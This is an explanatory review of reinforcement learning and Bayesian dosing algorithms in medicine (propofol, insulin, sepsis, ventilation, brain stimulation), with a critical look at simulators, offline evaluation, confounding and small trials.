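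Stopping the drug was harmless in these sessions, but the reverse error would be more worrying. Facial muscle activity can raise the index, and a controller that mistook this for waking would give more propofol to a patient who already had enough.

Another volunteer, who coughed heavily during the session and later admitted to having a cold, was close to the target only 28% of the time at the deeper level. One session ended early because staff set up the pump wrongly after changing a syringe. In pilot sessions, the index had swung up and down, probably because the software's smoothing of the signal added to the drug's delay. The team replaced the smoothing before the main study.

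The controller also took about 12.5 minutes to anaesthetise a volunteer, which would be too slow for a surgical team. An anaesthetist gives a large first dose and deals with any overshoot afterwards. The reward penalised every departure from the target, including overshoot, so the controller learned to approach it slowly. More training in the simulator would not have corrected this, because the slowness came from the reward.

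### Insulin controllers in hotel rooms

UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports a trial of an insulin controller run by a neural network. While staying at a hotel, fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used it for 20 hours and an advanced conventional controller for another 20. Their glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the conventional controller, a difference of about 12 minutes. The network needed a sixth of the computing power, which could let it run inside a pump.

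The release does not mention reinforcement learning. The trial shows that a network trained beforehand can, for a day and under close supervision, dose insulin about as well as the university's best controller. It does not show that learning by trial and error improves on that controller.

The university's next trial tests that more directly. Its automated system, AIDANET, already doses insulin without users having to announce meals. The new part, trained with reinforcement learning, gives an early dose when rising glucose suggests that the person has eaten. A computer simulation helped win FDA approval for the trial, according to UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025).

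In the trial registered as NCT06728059, sixteen adults first use AIDANET at home for a week. They then spend three days at a hotel, where each tries the system with and without machine-learning bolus priming, in random order, before using the version with priming at home for a week (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*). BiotechHunter's listing, which has the same title, gives the length of each hotel comparison as 18 hours.

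To limit the risk, staff watch the participants during their first hours with the new part before the participants take it home. Each participant must have a companion who knows what to do in an emergency and lives with them or within about 30 minutes of them. The trial excludes anyone who has had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past year.

The trial was due to finish in July 2025, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva still lists it as enrolling and shows no results. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026), a report from a diabetes technology conference, includes a talk on early AIDANET trial results by Marc Breton of the university. How much reinforcement learning adds is unknown without results comparing the system with and without the new part.

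### What simulators leave out

Simglucose takes two inputs, carbohydrate and insulin. A researcher can represent exercise, fever or stress only by changing the simulated patient's constants by hand. According to Close Concerns, the endocrinologist Rayhan Lal told the same conference that exercise remains the greatest challenge for fully automated insulin delivery. Motion sensors detect it imperfectly and may miss how intense it is, and aerobic and anaerobic exercise affect glucose differently.

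Virtual patients vary only in the ways their designers know about and choose to include. Moore and colleagues varied the rate at which propofol reached the brain between about 0.13 and 0.21 per minute during training. An earlier study of 18 healthy young volunteers had measured rates from 0.08 to 0.25, so even some of them fell outside the training range. In the team's own model, the same dose lowered the index to 76, or light sedation, at the slow end of the training range and to 54, or anaesthesia, at the fast end.

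Equipment faults are another gap. The propofol controller could not reliably cope with a long loss of the index signal, so Moore and colleagues say it should be one part of a larger system. Simulating critically ill and severely obese patients is a harder problem. They would gain the most from individual dosing, but the equations describe them poorly because researchers fitted the equations mainly to healthy people.

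A small human test can find common problems but can easily miss rarer ones. With 15 volunteers, the chance that at least one will have a problem is 96% if it affects one person in five, but only 26% if it affects one in 50. Natural sleep was a common problem, affecting more than half of those at risk. Illness is harder to catch. One volunteer in the propofol study happened to have a cold, and a study with stricter health checks would have missed its effect on the controller.

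Rare injuries are even less likely to show up in trials this small. The 15 adults at the hotel used the neural network for a total of 12.5 patient-days. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, even if nobody had a severe event, the true rate of such events could be as high as one day in five. The 112 patient-days of the home week in the new trial would lower this limit to about one day in 38, still far above an acceptable rate.

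Small trials are better at comparing averages, because each person tries both systems and can be compared with themselves. Suppose the difference in time in range between a person's two sessions has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across people. With 16 participants, the average difference has a margin of error of about 5 points. That is enough to detect a large improvement or a clear loss of control, but not the 2.7-point gain that Huang and colleagues found in virtual adults.

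The people who volunteer are also healthier than the people who will use the device. The insulin trial excludes patients with recent severe low blood sugar, advanced kidney disease or steroid treatment, with good reason. A simulator is also least likely to be accurate for these patients, so a good result in the trial would be weak evidence that the device works for them.

### What a learning controller has to beat

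Conventional controllers already adapt to patients without exploring. Close Concerns describes a trial in which 16 adults with type 2 diabetes briefly used an automated insulin system to find the right dose of long-acting insulin. Time in range rose by about 20 percentage points, to 67%, with no increase in time below range. Time in range stayed stable after they returned to injections at the dose the system had found. A comparison group whose doses were based on sensor readings did about as well.

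The system found these doses by reacting to each glucose reading, without trying a dose just to learn from it. This approach competes well with reinforcement learning when a treatment has one main setting and a quick, reliable measurement. Reinforcement learning has more to offer when the best action depends on events far ahead, such as a meal the patient has not announced.

Oxygen treatment can also be measured quickly, because a finger sensor shows blood oxygen within seconds. Devices that adjust oxygen automatically already keep patients in the target range for more of the time than staff do by hand. These devices normally follow fixed feedback rules rather than learning by trial and error. A learning controller would therefore have to improve on these devices, and a trial that compared it only with manual adjustment could make it look far more useful than it is.

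## Learning from hospital records

Researchers can simulate blood glucose with equations and train a program on the simulation, where its mistakes harm no patients. Nobody has equations of that quality for sepsis, but hospitals have recorded the treatment of many thousands of sepsis patients, including those who died. A program can learn from the failures in these records without causing new ones. The resulting policy is difficult to evaluate, however, because nobody has used it.

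### Learning which treatments to avoid

Most of this research aims to find the best treatment, but Dead-end Discovery, a 2021 method described in Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, identifies treatments to avoid. A *medical dead-end* is a state from which the patient will die regardless of later treatment. In a *rescue state*, at least one treatment is certain to lead to recovery or to another rescue state. Most patients are in states between these two.

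The method's safety rule is that the more likely a treatment is to lead to a dead-end, the less often a policy may choose it. If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate death, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. Nobody can read these probabilities directly from the records, so the program estimates them with an ordinary reinforcement learning calculation. The reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step, with no discounting, so a death two days later counts in full. Q(s, a), the best total reward possible after treatment a in state s, is then minus the lowest probability of death that any later care could achieve. A policy obeys the safety rule if

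probability of choosing a in state s ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

For example, a treatment might lead to a dead-end 80% of the time and otherwise to a state in which the best care saves three patients out of four. The lowest achievable probability of death is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, so the policy may choose this treatment at most 15% of the time. A second calculation, with a reward of 1 for recovery, gives the highest probability of recovery. The program flags a treatment or state when its estimates cross set thresholds, and a doctor decides what to do.

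According to Microsoft, the method provably needs exponentially less data than standard ones. This is partly because treatment involves a long series of decisions. In the sepsis data, there were 25 possible combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drug for each of the 18 four-hour blocks in 72 hours, which makes about 10²⁵ possible courses of treatment. To find the best one, a program has to know what good later care would achieve, and the records may contain few examples of it. A patient in a dead-end dies under any later care, so every patient who reached one is informative whatever the doctors did next.

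Very bad treatments are also easier to detect than slightly worse ones. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a death rate of 8% from one of 10% takes about 3,200 patients on each treatment, while distinguishing 50% from 10% takes about 17.

The method was applied to 19,611 patients with presumed sepsis in MIMIC, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. About 10% of them died. The method rarely raised flags for survivors, but it raised more and more flags as death approached for the patients who died. It estimated that more than 12% of the treatments these patients received 24 hours before death could have been harmful. It also classified 2.7% of them, about 50 people, as being on a path to a dead-end up to 48 hours before death. With looser thresholds, that share was close to 10%.

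Microsoft suggests that tens of thousands of people might survive if the method reduced US sepsis deaths, which exceed 200,000 a year. That is optimistic, because at the stricter threshold the method would flag about 5,400 deaths a year, and an alarm would help only if it came before the dead-end. The flags are also not proof that another treatment would have saved anyone, since very sick patients both receive unusual treatments and die more often. The team did not study how the alarms would affect care and says nobody should use the method clinically without further testing.

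An algorithm that learns on patients could still use the estimates as a safety filter from its first day. The safety critics of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, by contrast, had to be trained on failures that occurred during learning.

### When sicker patients get stronger treatment

Hospital records show what happened after each treatment, but doctors had reasons for choosing that treatment. In an invented example, half of 400 patients are severely ill, and doctors usually give those patients the stronger of two drugs.

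| | Stronger drug | Weaker drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 64 of 160 died (40%) | 20 of 40 died (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 2 of 40 died (5%) | 16 of 160 died (10%) |
| All patients | 66 of 200 died (33%) | 36 of 200 died (18%) |

The stronger drug lowers the death rate in both groups, but a program that ignored severity would estimate that the drug nearly doubles it. This is called *confounding*. Comparing patients of similar severity removes it, provided that the records contain everything about severity that influenced the doctors. If a doctor chose the stronger drug because the patient looked grey and confused, and nobody wrote that down, the program can't correct for it. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error. Trials avoid the problem by assigning treatments at random.

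### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would perform from the records of patients whom doctors treated differently. One standard method is *importance sampling*, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used to score an insulin policy. It gives more weight to patients who happened to receive what the new policy would have chosen. A patient's weight is the product, over all their decisions, of

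probability that the new policy chooses this action ÷ probability that the clinicians choose it

The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. The records contain no outcomes to weight for actions that clinicians never chose, so Jiang and Xie require coverage.

Take 125 patients, each with three decisions between a usual dose and a high one. The clinicians choose the high dose 20% of the time, and the new policy would choose it 80% of the time. Each high dose multiplies a patient's weight by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each usual dose multiplies it by 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A typical sample would look like this:

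| High doses received | Patients | Survivors | Weight of each patient | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 or 0 | 64 | 51% |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 38% |
| 1 | 48 | 42 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 0 | 64 | 60 | 0.016 | 1% |

The new policy's estimated survival rate is 92% if the one patient with three high doses survived, but 41% if that patient died. The clinicians' rate is 90%. The *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 3.6, so the 125 records give about as much information as three or four patients treated under the new policy.

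Longer treatments make the problem far worse. With the same probabilities and 18 decisions, as in the sepsis data, it would take about 1.6 billion records to match one patient treated under the new policy. If the new policy instead chose the high dose 30% of the time, it would take about three records over the same 18 decisions. Researchers can therefore use records to evaluate small changes to current care, but can learn almost nothing from them about large ones.

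Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying probabilities by training a model to predict the total reward a policy would earn. It can use every patient, but it has to extrapolate wherever the policy departs from recorded care, so high scores need cautious reading. In 2021, for example, *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* estimated a return of 83.3 for VentAI, a policy for ventilator settings, against 51.1 for clinicians. But VentAI recommended changing the settings more often than clinicians did, and records provide the weakest evidence where a policy differs from them.

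### Records that put the effect before the cause

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning is simplest when decisions come at regular intervals, but hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular ones. Researchers therefore usually divide the records into time blocks of equal length, often four hours. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies that applied offline learning to healthcare and found that 43 did this.

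Many sepsis studies summarise a patient's vital signs over a block of time and pair the summary with the treatment from the same block, which can confuse the order of events. Suppose a nurse starts a blood-pressure drug at 8:30 and the drug works. The average pressure from 8:00 to 12:00 then looks healthy, and the program learns that doctors give the drug to patients with healthy pressure. That average includes readings the doctor did not have at 8:30.

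Shengpu Tang of Emory University and colleagues found this misalignment in 80% of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including their own earlier work. In simulations built on clinical data, policies trained this way would have overtreated or undertreated patients in nearly half of all states, and they left mortality unchanged. Testing doesn't reveal the error if the test data contain it too. Pairing each treatment with the summary of the block before it fixes the error, and policies trained that way reduced simulated mortality by 8 to 10%.

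This fix creates another problem when staff respond within minutes, as they do with insulin. In the MIMIC records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, Frost and colleagues found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, typically 14 minutes later. Suppose a reading is high at 9:00 and a nurse raises the rate at 9:14. With four-hour blocks and the fix in place, the program pairs the increase with the patient's normal glucose from the early morning. It includes the high reading in the average for the block in which the nurse raised the rate, and treats that average as the result of the decision, so the extra insulin appears to have raised the patient's glucose.

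This happened in more than 70% of cases even with one-hour blocks, and more often with longer ones. Arithmetic gives a similar figure, since two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour block about 77% of the time and in the same four-hour block about 94% of the time. Averaging also hides dangerous readings, since 50 and 150 mg/dL average to a healthy 100.

### A simulated trial of the four-hour block

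To measure the effect on treatment, Frost and colleagues ran an experiment on the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator, modified so that the time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours. A policy that performed at 70 to 80% of the best level represented a competent but imperfect clinician. It generated 10 million steps of treatment data, equivalent to about 190 years.

The team prepared four versions of these data. One kept the original decision times, one recorded a separate decision every 10 minutes, and the other two used two-hour and four-hour blocks. They trained three algorithms on each version, one that copied the stand-in clinician and two designed to improve on the clinician's decisions without straying far from the data. They repeated each training run 50 times and tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients not used in training.

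Both improving algorithms clearly beat the stand-in clinician when they learned from the original decision times. With four-hour blocks, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than when trained on the original times. Policies trained on two-hour blocks did not beat the clinician either. Only policies trained on the original times consistently increased time in range and reduced the share of runs that ended early because glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL.

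The scores from the records did not reveal any of this. For policies trained on blocks, fitted Q-evaluation predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the clinician's, but the policies only matched the clinician or did worse. Its predictions were fairly accurate for policies trained on the original times. An ethics committee that saw only the scores could have approved a human trial of a policy worse than existing care.

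The effect may be larger or smaller in hospitals. Decision times in the simulator were random, whereas nurses check sooner when a patient looks worse. The team also tested only algorithms that learn without building a model of the patient, and says that grouping data into blocks may lose more information from the simple simulated state than from a full hospital record. Still, the results cast doubt on earlier scores from four-hour data, including those of VentAI and Dead-end Discovery.

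Frost and Harris (2026) later published *Insulin4RL*, a dataset that keeps the natural timing of 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive care patients. Hospital records rarely show that a nurse looked at a glucose reading and chose to change nothing, so the dataset counts every glucose measurement as a decision to continue, stop or change the infusion. Frost and Harris also removed decisions that changed the rate by more than 5.5 units an hour, so a policy trained on these data has no evidence about larger changes.

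### A guardian for unfamiliar states

Algorithms that learn from records usually stay close to the actions doctors took. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that this is not enough, because a series of familiar actions can lead to an unfamiliar state. A doctor might reasonably give a litre of fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. A policy that did so every four hours for two days could leave the patient with far more fluid than almost anyone in the records, so its predictions for that patient would be guesses.

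Their method, OGSRL, first uses the records to fit a model of how patients respond. It then trains a classifier, the *guardian*, to recognise combinations of state and treatment unlike the recorded ones. Finally, it solves a constrained Markov decision process in which visiting such combinations adds a safety cost. Yan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the resulting policy stays within the region covered by the records with high probability over a set number of steps.

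On MIMIC sepsis records, they estimate that the policy would reduce mortality by 78% and raise the reward by 51% compared with clinicians' decisions. If 10% of patients die under current care, a 78% reduction would leave about 2%, which would be extraordinary for any sepsis treatment. The guardian keeps the policy in regions where there are data to fit the model, but it cannot remove confounding from those data. In the example of the two drugs, all the combinations are common in the records, so a guardian would accept them all, and a model that ignored severity would still favour the worse drug.

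### VentPilot and the problem of easy patients

Few policies learned from records have been tested beyond retrospective evaluation. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 used only retrospective evaluation, two used a simulator and three included a trial on people.

VentPilot, a recent system for ventilator settings, is among those with only retrospective evidence. Lee and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. It learned from recorded treatment and from the preferences of intensive care specialists. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that the VentPilot study included 4,296 adults, with 3,002 in the development data, 283 in an internal test at a hospital in Seoul, and 1,011 in an external test at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

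Patients whose actual treatment was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had more *ventilator-free days* (days alive and off the ventilator), by 5.0 days in the internal test and 3.1 in the larger external one. Such a gain would matter a great deal to patients, but the patients had not been assigned to follow VentPilot's advice. Nonalgorithmic points out that agreement with the algorithm may be more common in patients who are easier to manage. A patient with fairly healthy lungs does well on standard settings and comes off the ventilator sooner, whereas a patient who keeps getting worse needs unusual settings. The study weighted patients to adjust for measured differences, but weighting cannot correct for unrecorded ones.

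VentPilot's developers call for further clinical evaluation of its safety, usability and effect. One cautious next step is to run such a system alongside doctors. The study protocol *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* describes a plan to do this at several hospitals with another ventilation system. The study's main measure is the share of time that clinicians' settings fall within the system's recommended ranges. Running the system this way can reveal advice that doctors consider strange or dangerous before anyone follows it, but agreement with doctors does not show that the advice would improve on their care.

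### From records to inpatients with diabetes

Wang, Liu and colleagues built RL-DITR, an insulin dosing system, from the records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment. They first trained a *patient model*, a neural network that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin, and then trained a dosing policy on patients simulated by this model. They also penalized the policy for departing from the doses that doctors had given, which keeps it near known practice but limits how much it can improve on the doctors.

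The patient model's predictions were off by 2.1 mmol/L on average, or about 38 mg/dL, and by slightly more at another hospital. With an error of that size, a patient predicted to be at 100 mg/dL could actually have low blood glucose. The team also found that patients did better when their actual doses were close to the ones the system recommended. That comparison has the same weakness as VentPilot's, because patients with unstable glucose are more likely to need unusual doses.

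The researchers then tested RL-DITR in three stages. First, an expert panel chose reference doses for 40 past patients. RL-DITR's doses differed from these by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. Next, specialists reviewed its advice at the bedside for 20 patients. Finally, 16 inpatients received doses from the system for up to five days, and a doctor could reject any of them.

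In those 16 patients, mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (200 to 155 mg/dL) between the first and last 24 hours. Time in range rose from 61% to 86%, and time below 70 mg/dL stayed at just over 1%. Doctors adopted 90% of the recommendations.

The trial had no comparison group, though, and glucose often improves when patients enter hospital and receive regular meals and daily dose adjustments. To calculate the sample size, the team assumed, from the literature and earlier patients at the hospital, that doctors adjusting insulin themselves would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting value of 11. Mean glucose also fell by 2.5 mmol/L with RL-DITR. The trial shows that doctors could use the system without obvious harm, but gives no reason to think it worked better than doctors would have without it.

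None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but the true rate could be as high as 17%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that supplied the missing comparison, probably for the same system or a closely related one. The paper describes its system only as AI-based, but the two papers share several authors and a hospital. The trial assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes to receive insulin doses from either the system or senior specialists for five days. Time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The difference could plausibly be anything from 2.7 points in the specialists' favour to 8.0 in the system's, so the system met the trial's standard of being at most 6 points worse.

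Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia. Since only 75 patients used the system, the upper limit on the rate is about 4% over five days, which is far too high to rule out a serious problem. Doctors also reviewed every dose and adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations. The absence of severe events is therefore evidence only about the system under a doctor's supervision, and the effects the eight rejected recommendations would have had are unknown.

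## Studies in which the algorithm learned from the people it treated

The policies tested on people in the last two sections were learned beforehand from simulated patients or hospital records. In a few studies, the algorithm kept changing its policy based on the treated person's responses. Some of these algorithms use reinforcement learning. Others use Bayesian methods, which combine a person's earlier settings with new data to choose the next setting and do not plan a sequence of actions. Both carry the same risk, because every setting they try is part of someone's treatment.

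### How ABBA changes a person's doses

Many people with diabetes inject insulin with a pen and check their glucose with a few finger-prick tests a day. They take a long-acting dose for the whole day and a rapid-acting dose with each meal. The Adaptive Basal-Bolus Advisor (ABBA), from the University of Bern, recommends both doses, which the person then injects. *A Dual Mode Adaptive Basal-Bolus Advisor Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early version. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues, 2025) describes a later one, which uses the ordinary dose calculator's formula but multiplies the carbohydrate and correction terms by P, a factor for the person's physical state.

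ABBA learns a carbohydrate ratio and a value of P for each of the three main meals, plus the long-acting dose, which makes seven settings in all. It changes the mealtime settings after each meal and the long-acting dose once a day, by a method called *actor-critic* learning. The actor is the policy that changes the setting, and the critic estimates how much cost will follow from the present state. One update works like this:

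1. ABBA averages how far the readings since the last update were above 180 mg/dL and how far they were below 70, and rescales each average to a score from 0 to 1.
2. It adds the two scores to get a cost. For type 1 diabetes the low score counts ten times as much as the high score.
3. It compares this cost, plus the critic's estimate of later costs, with what the critic had predicted before the meal.
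4. It uses the difference to correct both the critic and the actor.
5. The actor multiplies the scores by its learned weights to get a percentage change in the setting.

Suppose the scores after dinner are 0.1 for highs and 0.05 for lows. The cost is 0.1 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.6. The critic had predicted a total cost of 0.5 from the earlier state and predicts 0.3 from the new one. If later costs count 90% as much as current ones, the difference between the updated estimate and the earlier prediction is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.37. The dinner dose turned out worse than predicted, so ABBA changes the weights that produced it.

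For type 2 diabetes, Panagiotou and colleagues reverse the weighting, so high glucose counts ten times as much as low glucose. People with type 2 diabetes generally have fewer severe lows, but this weighting would penalize them only lightly in someone prone to them.

The policy has only 18 learned weights for all seven settings, while the propofol controller of Moore and colleagues had a table with 15 million entries. For the carbohydrate ratios, ABBA also averages the learned change with a fixed rule that gives more insulin after high readings and less after low ones. When all the readings are in range, it changes nothing.

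An earlier version of ABBA added random variation to its doses. Panagiotou and colleagues removed the variation, which made the algorithm simpler and more stable. ABBA now learns from the patient without exploring, so it cannot detect when a smaller dose would have worked equally well.

### Starting values and limits

A person's doctor chooses ABBA's starting settings. For the first two weeks, the person follows a standard dose calculator and wears a glucose sensor. ABBA uses these data to set its initial weights, based on how well active insulin predicts later glucose. It also learns more cautiously in people whose glucose varies a lot. After these two weeks, it needs only finger-prick readings.

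Each setting must stay between half and double its starting value, but changes to two settings can together quadruple a dose. If the carbohydrate ratio starts at 10 grams per unit and P starts at 1, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate calls for 6 units when glucose is on target. If the ratio falls to its limit of 5 and P rises to its limit of 2, the same meal calls for 24 units, less any insulin still active. No doctor would regard a fourfold dose as safe, so the limits alone could not protect a patient if the learning went wrong.

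ABBA also keeps the long-acting dose at or above a quarter of the previous day's total insulin. This guards against giving too little, but it could keep the dose too high in someone whose needs have suddenly dropped, for example after several days of hard exercise.

### Ninety days on virtual adults

Panagiotou and colleagues compared ABBA with a standard calculator on 101 virtual adults with type 1 diabetes and 101 with type 2, for 90 days each. The virtual adults ate three meals and a snack a day and misjudged how much carbohydrate they ate. Those with type 1 diabetes became less sensitive to insulin early each morning. The starting settings contained random errors of up to 10% to imitate a doctor's imperfect estimate.

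| Average per person | Type 1, ABBA | Type 1, standard | Type 2, ABBA | Type 2, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 80.1% | 70.6% | 80.1% | 68.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 7.9% |
| Time below 50 mg/dL | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| Low-glucose events in 90 days | 10.9 | 35.1 | 11.7 | 52.8 |
| Lowest glucose reached (mg/dL) | 47 | 50 | 65 | 73 |

ABBA cut the number of glucose lows by more than two-thirds, but the deepest lows were no milder. Time below range would therefore show a large improvement in safety, but the worst reading would show none.

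The early weeks matter most for safety, because the algorithm has the least data then. In the first four weeks, ABBA reduced the time that virtual adults with type 1 diabetes spent with glucose below 70 mg/dL by 3.5 percentage points compared with the standard calculator. Time in range rose by only 2.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points across the virtual adults, but the gain had grown to 13 points by the last four weeks. If the gains follow a bell curve, about three in ten virtual adults spent less time in range with ABBA in the first four weeks, and about one in ten still did in the last four.

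The standard calculator was a weak baseline because it kept the same formula for all 90 days, even in the type 2 group, where people spent almost 8% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL. A doctor would have lowered those doses. Panagiotou and colleagues did not test the fixed rule without the learned part, at least in the main comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from giving less insulin after low glucose.

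The virtual adults followed every recommendation and never exercised. They measured glucose before each meal and at bedtime, so ABBA got about four readings a day. A low between 3 and 4 a.m., like the one in the earlier sensor trace, would usually not show up in those readings. If glucose fell below 30 mg/dL, the simulator gave the person a glucose tablet and sent ABBA the reading, but few real patients would be tested at that moment.

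### ABBA in people

The Bern group has since tried ABBA in adults with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin. *AI for personalized diabetes management*, from ARTORG, the university's biomedical engineering centre, describes this as a first-in-human feasibility study. *Personalising Diabetes Care in Europe and Beyond*, an announcement from EURICE, a consultancy that helps to run the project, calls the study successful. Neither gives the number of participants, how long they used ABBA or how many episodes of low blood sugar they had.

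EURICE also announced the start of a much larger trial, MELISSA, which compares ABBA with standard care in about 500 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes over 22 weeks. The trial runs in Denmark, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, and doctors have access to the system through a web service. Participants must enter their carbohydrates before eating to get a mealtime recommendation. If they do not inject within 30 minutes, the app prompts them for a reason, which should help ABBA avoid learning from doses that nobody took.

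The trial seems to have published no results. The project's coordinators reported that a Bern researcher presented "initial results" in January 2026, but they gave no figures (EURICE's *European Innovations in Diabetes Management Take Centre Stage at Diatec 2026* (2026)). CORDIS's *Mobile Artificial Intelligence Solution for Diabetes Adaptive Care*, the European Union's list of the project's outputs, includes simulation results but no clinical ones. ARTORG Center's *Adaptive Diabetes Management* describes the trial as still under way, and the project runs until May 2027 (EURICE's *MELISSA*).

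MELISSA could show whether ABBA improves average glucose, but it will be less informative about severe lows. If half the participants use ABBA for the full 22 weeks, they will contribute about 105 patient-years. If the rate under standard care is one severe low per ten patient-years, the ABBA group would have about 10 severe lows at that rate and 21 if ABBA doubled the risk. A trial of this size would detect a doubling less than half the time.

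### Weekly dose learning at McGill

The best published evidence from people comes from a randomised trial at McGill University in Montreal, reported in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025). The 84 participants had type 1 diabetes with poor glucose control and injected insulin. For 12 weeks, half of them used an app whose settings a Bayesian algorithm updated every week. The other half used the same app, but only they or their doctors changed its settings.

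Each week the algorithm fits a model of the person's glucose to the last seven days of sensor readings, meals and doses. It works out which settings would have given the best control that week, and recommends settings between those and the current ones. If the current long-acting dose is 20 units and the best dose appears to be 26, it might recommend 22 when the estimate is uncertain and 25 when the model fits well. A separate rule makes the recommendation less aggressive if glucose tends to fall low after meals.

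The main outcome was HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin that carries glucose, which reflects average blood glucose over about three months. It fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the algorithm and from 8.6% to 8.5% without it, a difference of 0.4 percentage points (plausible range 0.05 to 0.75). HbA1c rose by at least half a point in 2% of the algorithm group and 21% of the other group. Time in range and time below range did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the older sensors were inaccurate and the groups were small.

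Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by too little insulin. Both the clinical team and the participants could have stopped a bad recommendation. A member of the team had to approve any setting that had moved more than 30% from its starting value or from the last approved change. This happened 50 times, and the team approved every change without altering it. Participants entered their own glucose reading before each dose and could inject a different dose from the one recommended. They overrode 41 of the 504 recommendations.

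By the final week, the algorithm had changed the long-acting dose by more than 20% in 15 of its 42 users, compared with 2 in the other group. It had raised both kinds of dose in 12 people and lowered both in 11, so a general rule such as raising everyone's doses would not have worked.

Kobayati and colleagues list three earlier randomised trials of similar advisors, with 37 to 80 participants each, none of which improved glucose control. One of them tested ABC4D, which adjusts doses by comparing each meal with similar past meals. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, ABC4D was safe but no better than a fixed calculator. Users accepted 78.7% of its mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% of the fixed calculator's, and when they changed a dose, they tended to reduce it more.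 If such an algorithm learned from its recommendations instead of the doses people injected, it would make the recording error described earlier for safety filters.

HealthDay (2017) reported a 12-week trial with 30 adults in which an algorithm adjusted an insulin pump's background insulin every week and its carbohydrate ratio every four weeks. Clinicians and patients reviewed the changes. HbA1c fell, but the trial had no comparison group.

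### Tuning electrical stimulation in patients

Brain stimulation gives an algorithm much faster feedback than insulin dosing does. In 2022, Parisa Sarikhani and colleagues reported on a system for treating tremor in nine people with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. A smartwatch measured the tremor, and Bayesian optimisation chose the next stimulation setting. The search took about 15 settings per person when a clinician set the maximum strength in advance, and about 18 when the algorithm had to find the tolerable limit itself. The chosen settings suppressed tremor about as well as those that clinicians had found earlier.

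Finding the limit therefore took only three more trials on average, but this limit was the strength of current at which a patient starts to feel unpleasant side effects. These usually stop soon after the current is reduced, so the patient can report them before any lasting harm occurs. A patient cannot warn of a severe low in blood sugar in the same way, because the insulin that causes it may have been injected two hours earlier.

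In 2018, Yanan Sui, who led the work on SafeOpt, and colleagues applied a related algorithm, StageOpt, to spinal cord stimulation. StageOpt first uses its trials to enlarge the set of safe settings, then searches that set for the best one. They tested it on artificial problems and in clinical experiments. It can learn from a measured score or from a patient's preference between two settings, which is useful when comfort is part of the goal.

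### Six rats, five days each

Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, tested the approach for psychiatric conditions, where doctors have no quick sign, such as a change in tremor, that a setting is working. In their task, rats switch repeatedly between two rules to find food. Stimulation of one brain region makes the rats respond faster without making more errors.

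The algorithm tuned the strength of the current for each rat. After every trial it added the rat's reaction time to its data, refitted a Gaussian process, and chose the next current in about a second. Each rat completed 775 trials over five days, and the current never exceeded 350 microamps. In all six rats the search settled on a current that shortened reaction times by about as much as the standard 300 microamps.

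The algorithm did not beat the standard setting, but it took only five days per animal, while the team had needed months of tests on many rats to find that setting. On alternate days the team tried currents spread evenly across the whole range, regardless of the results. Those sessions pointed to similar best currents but took longer.

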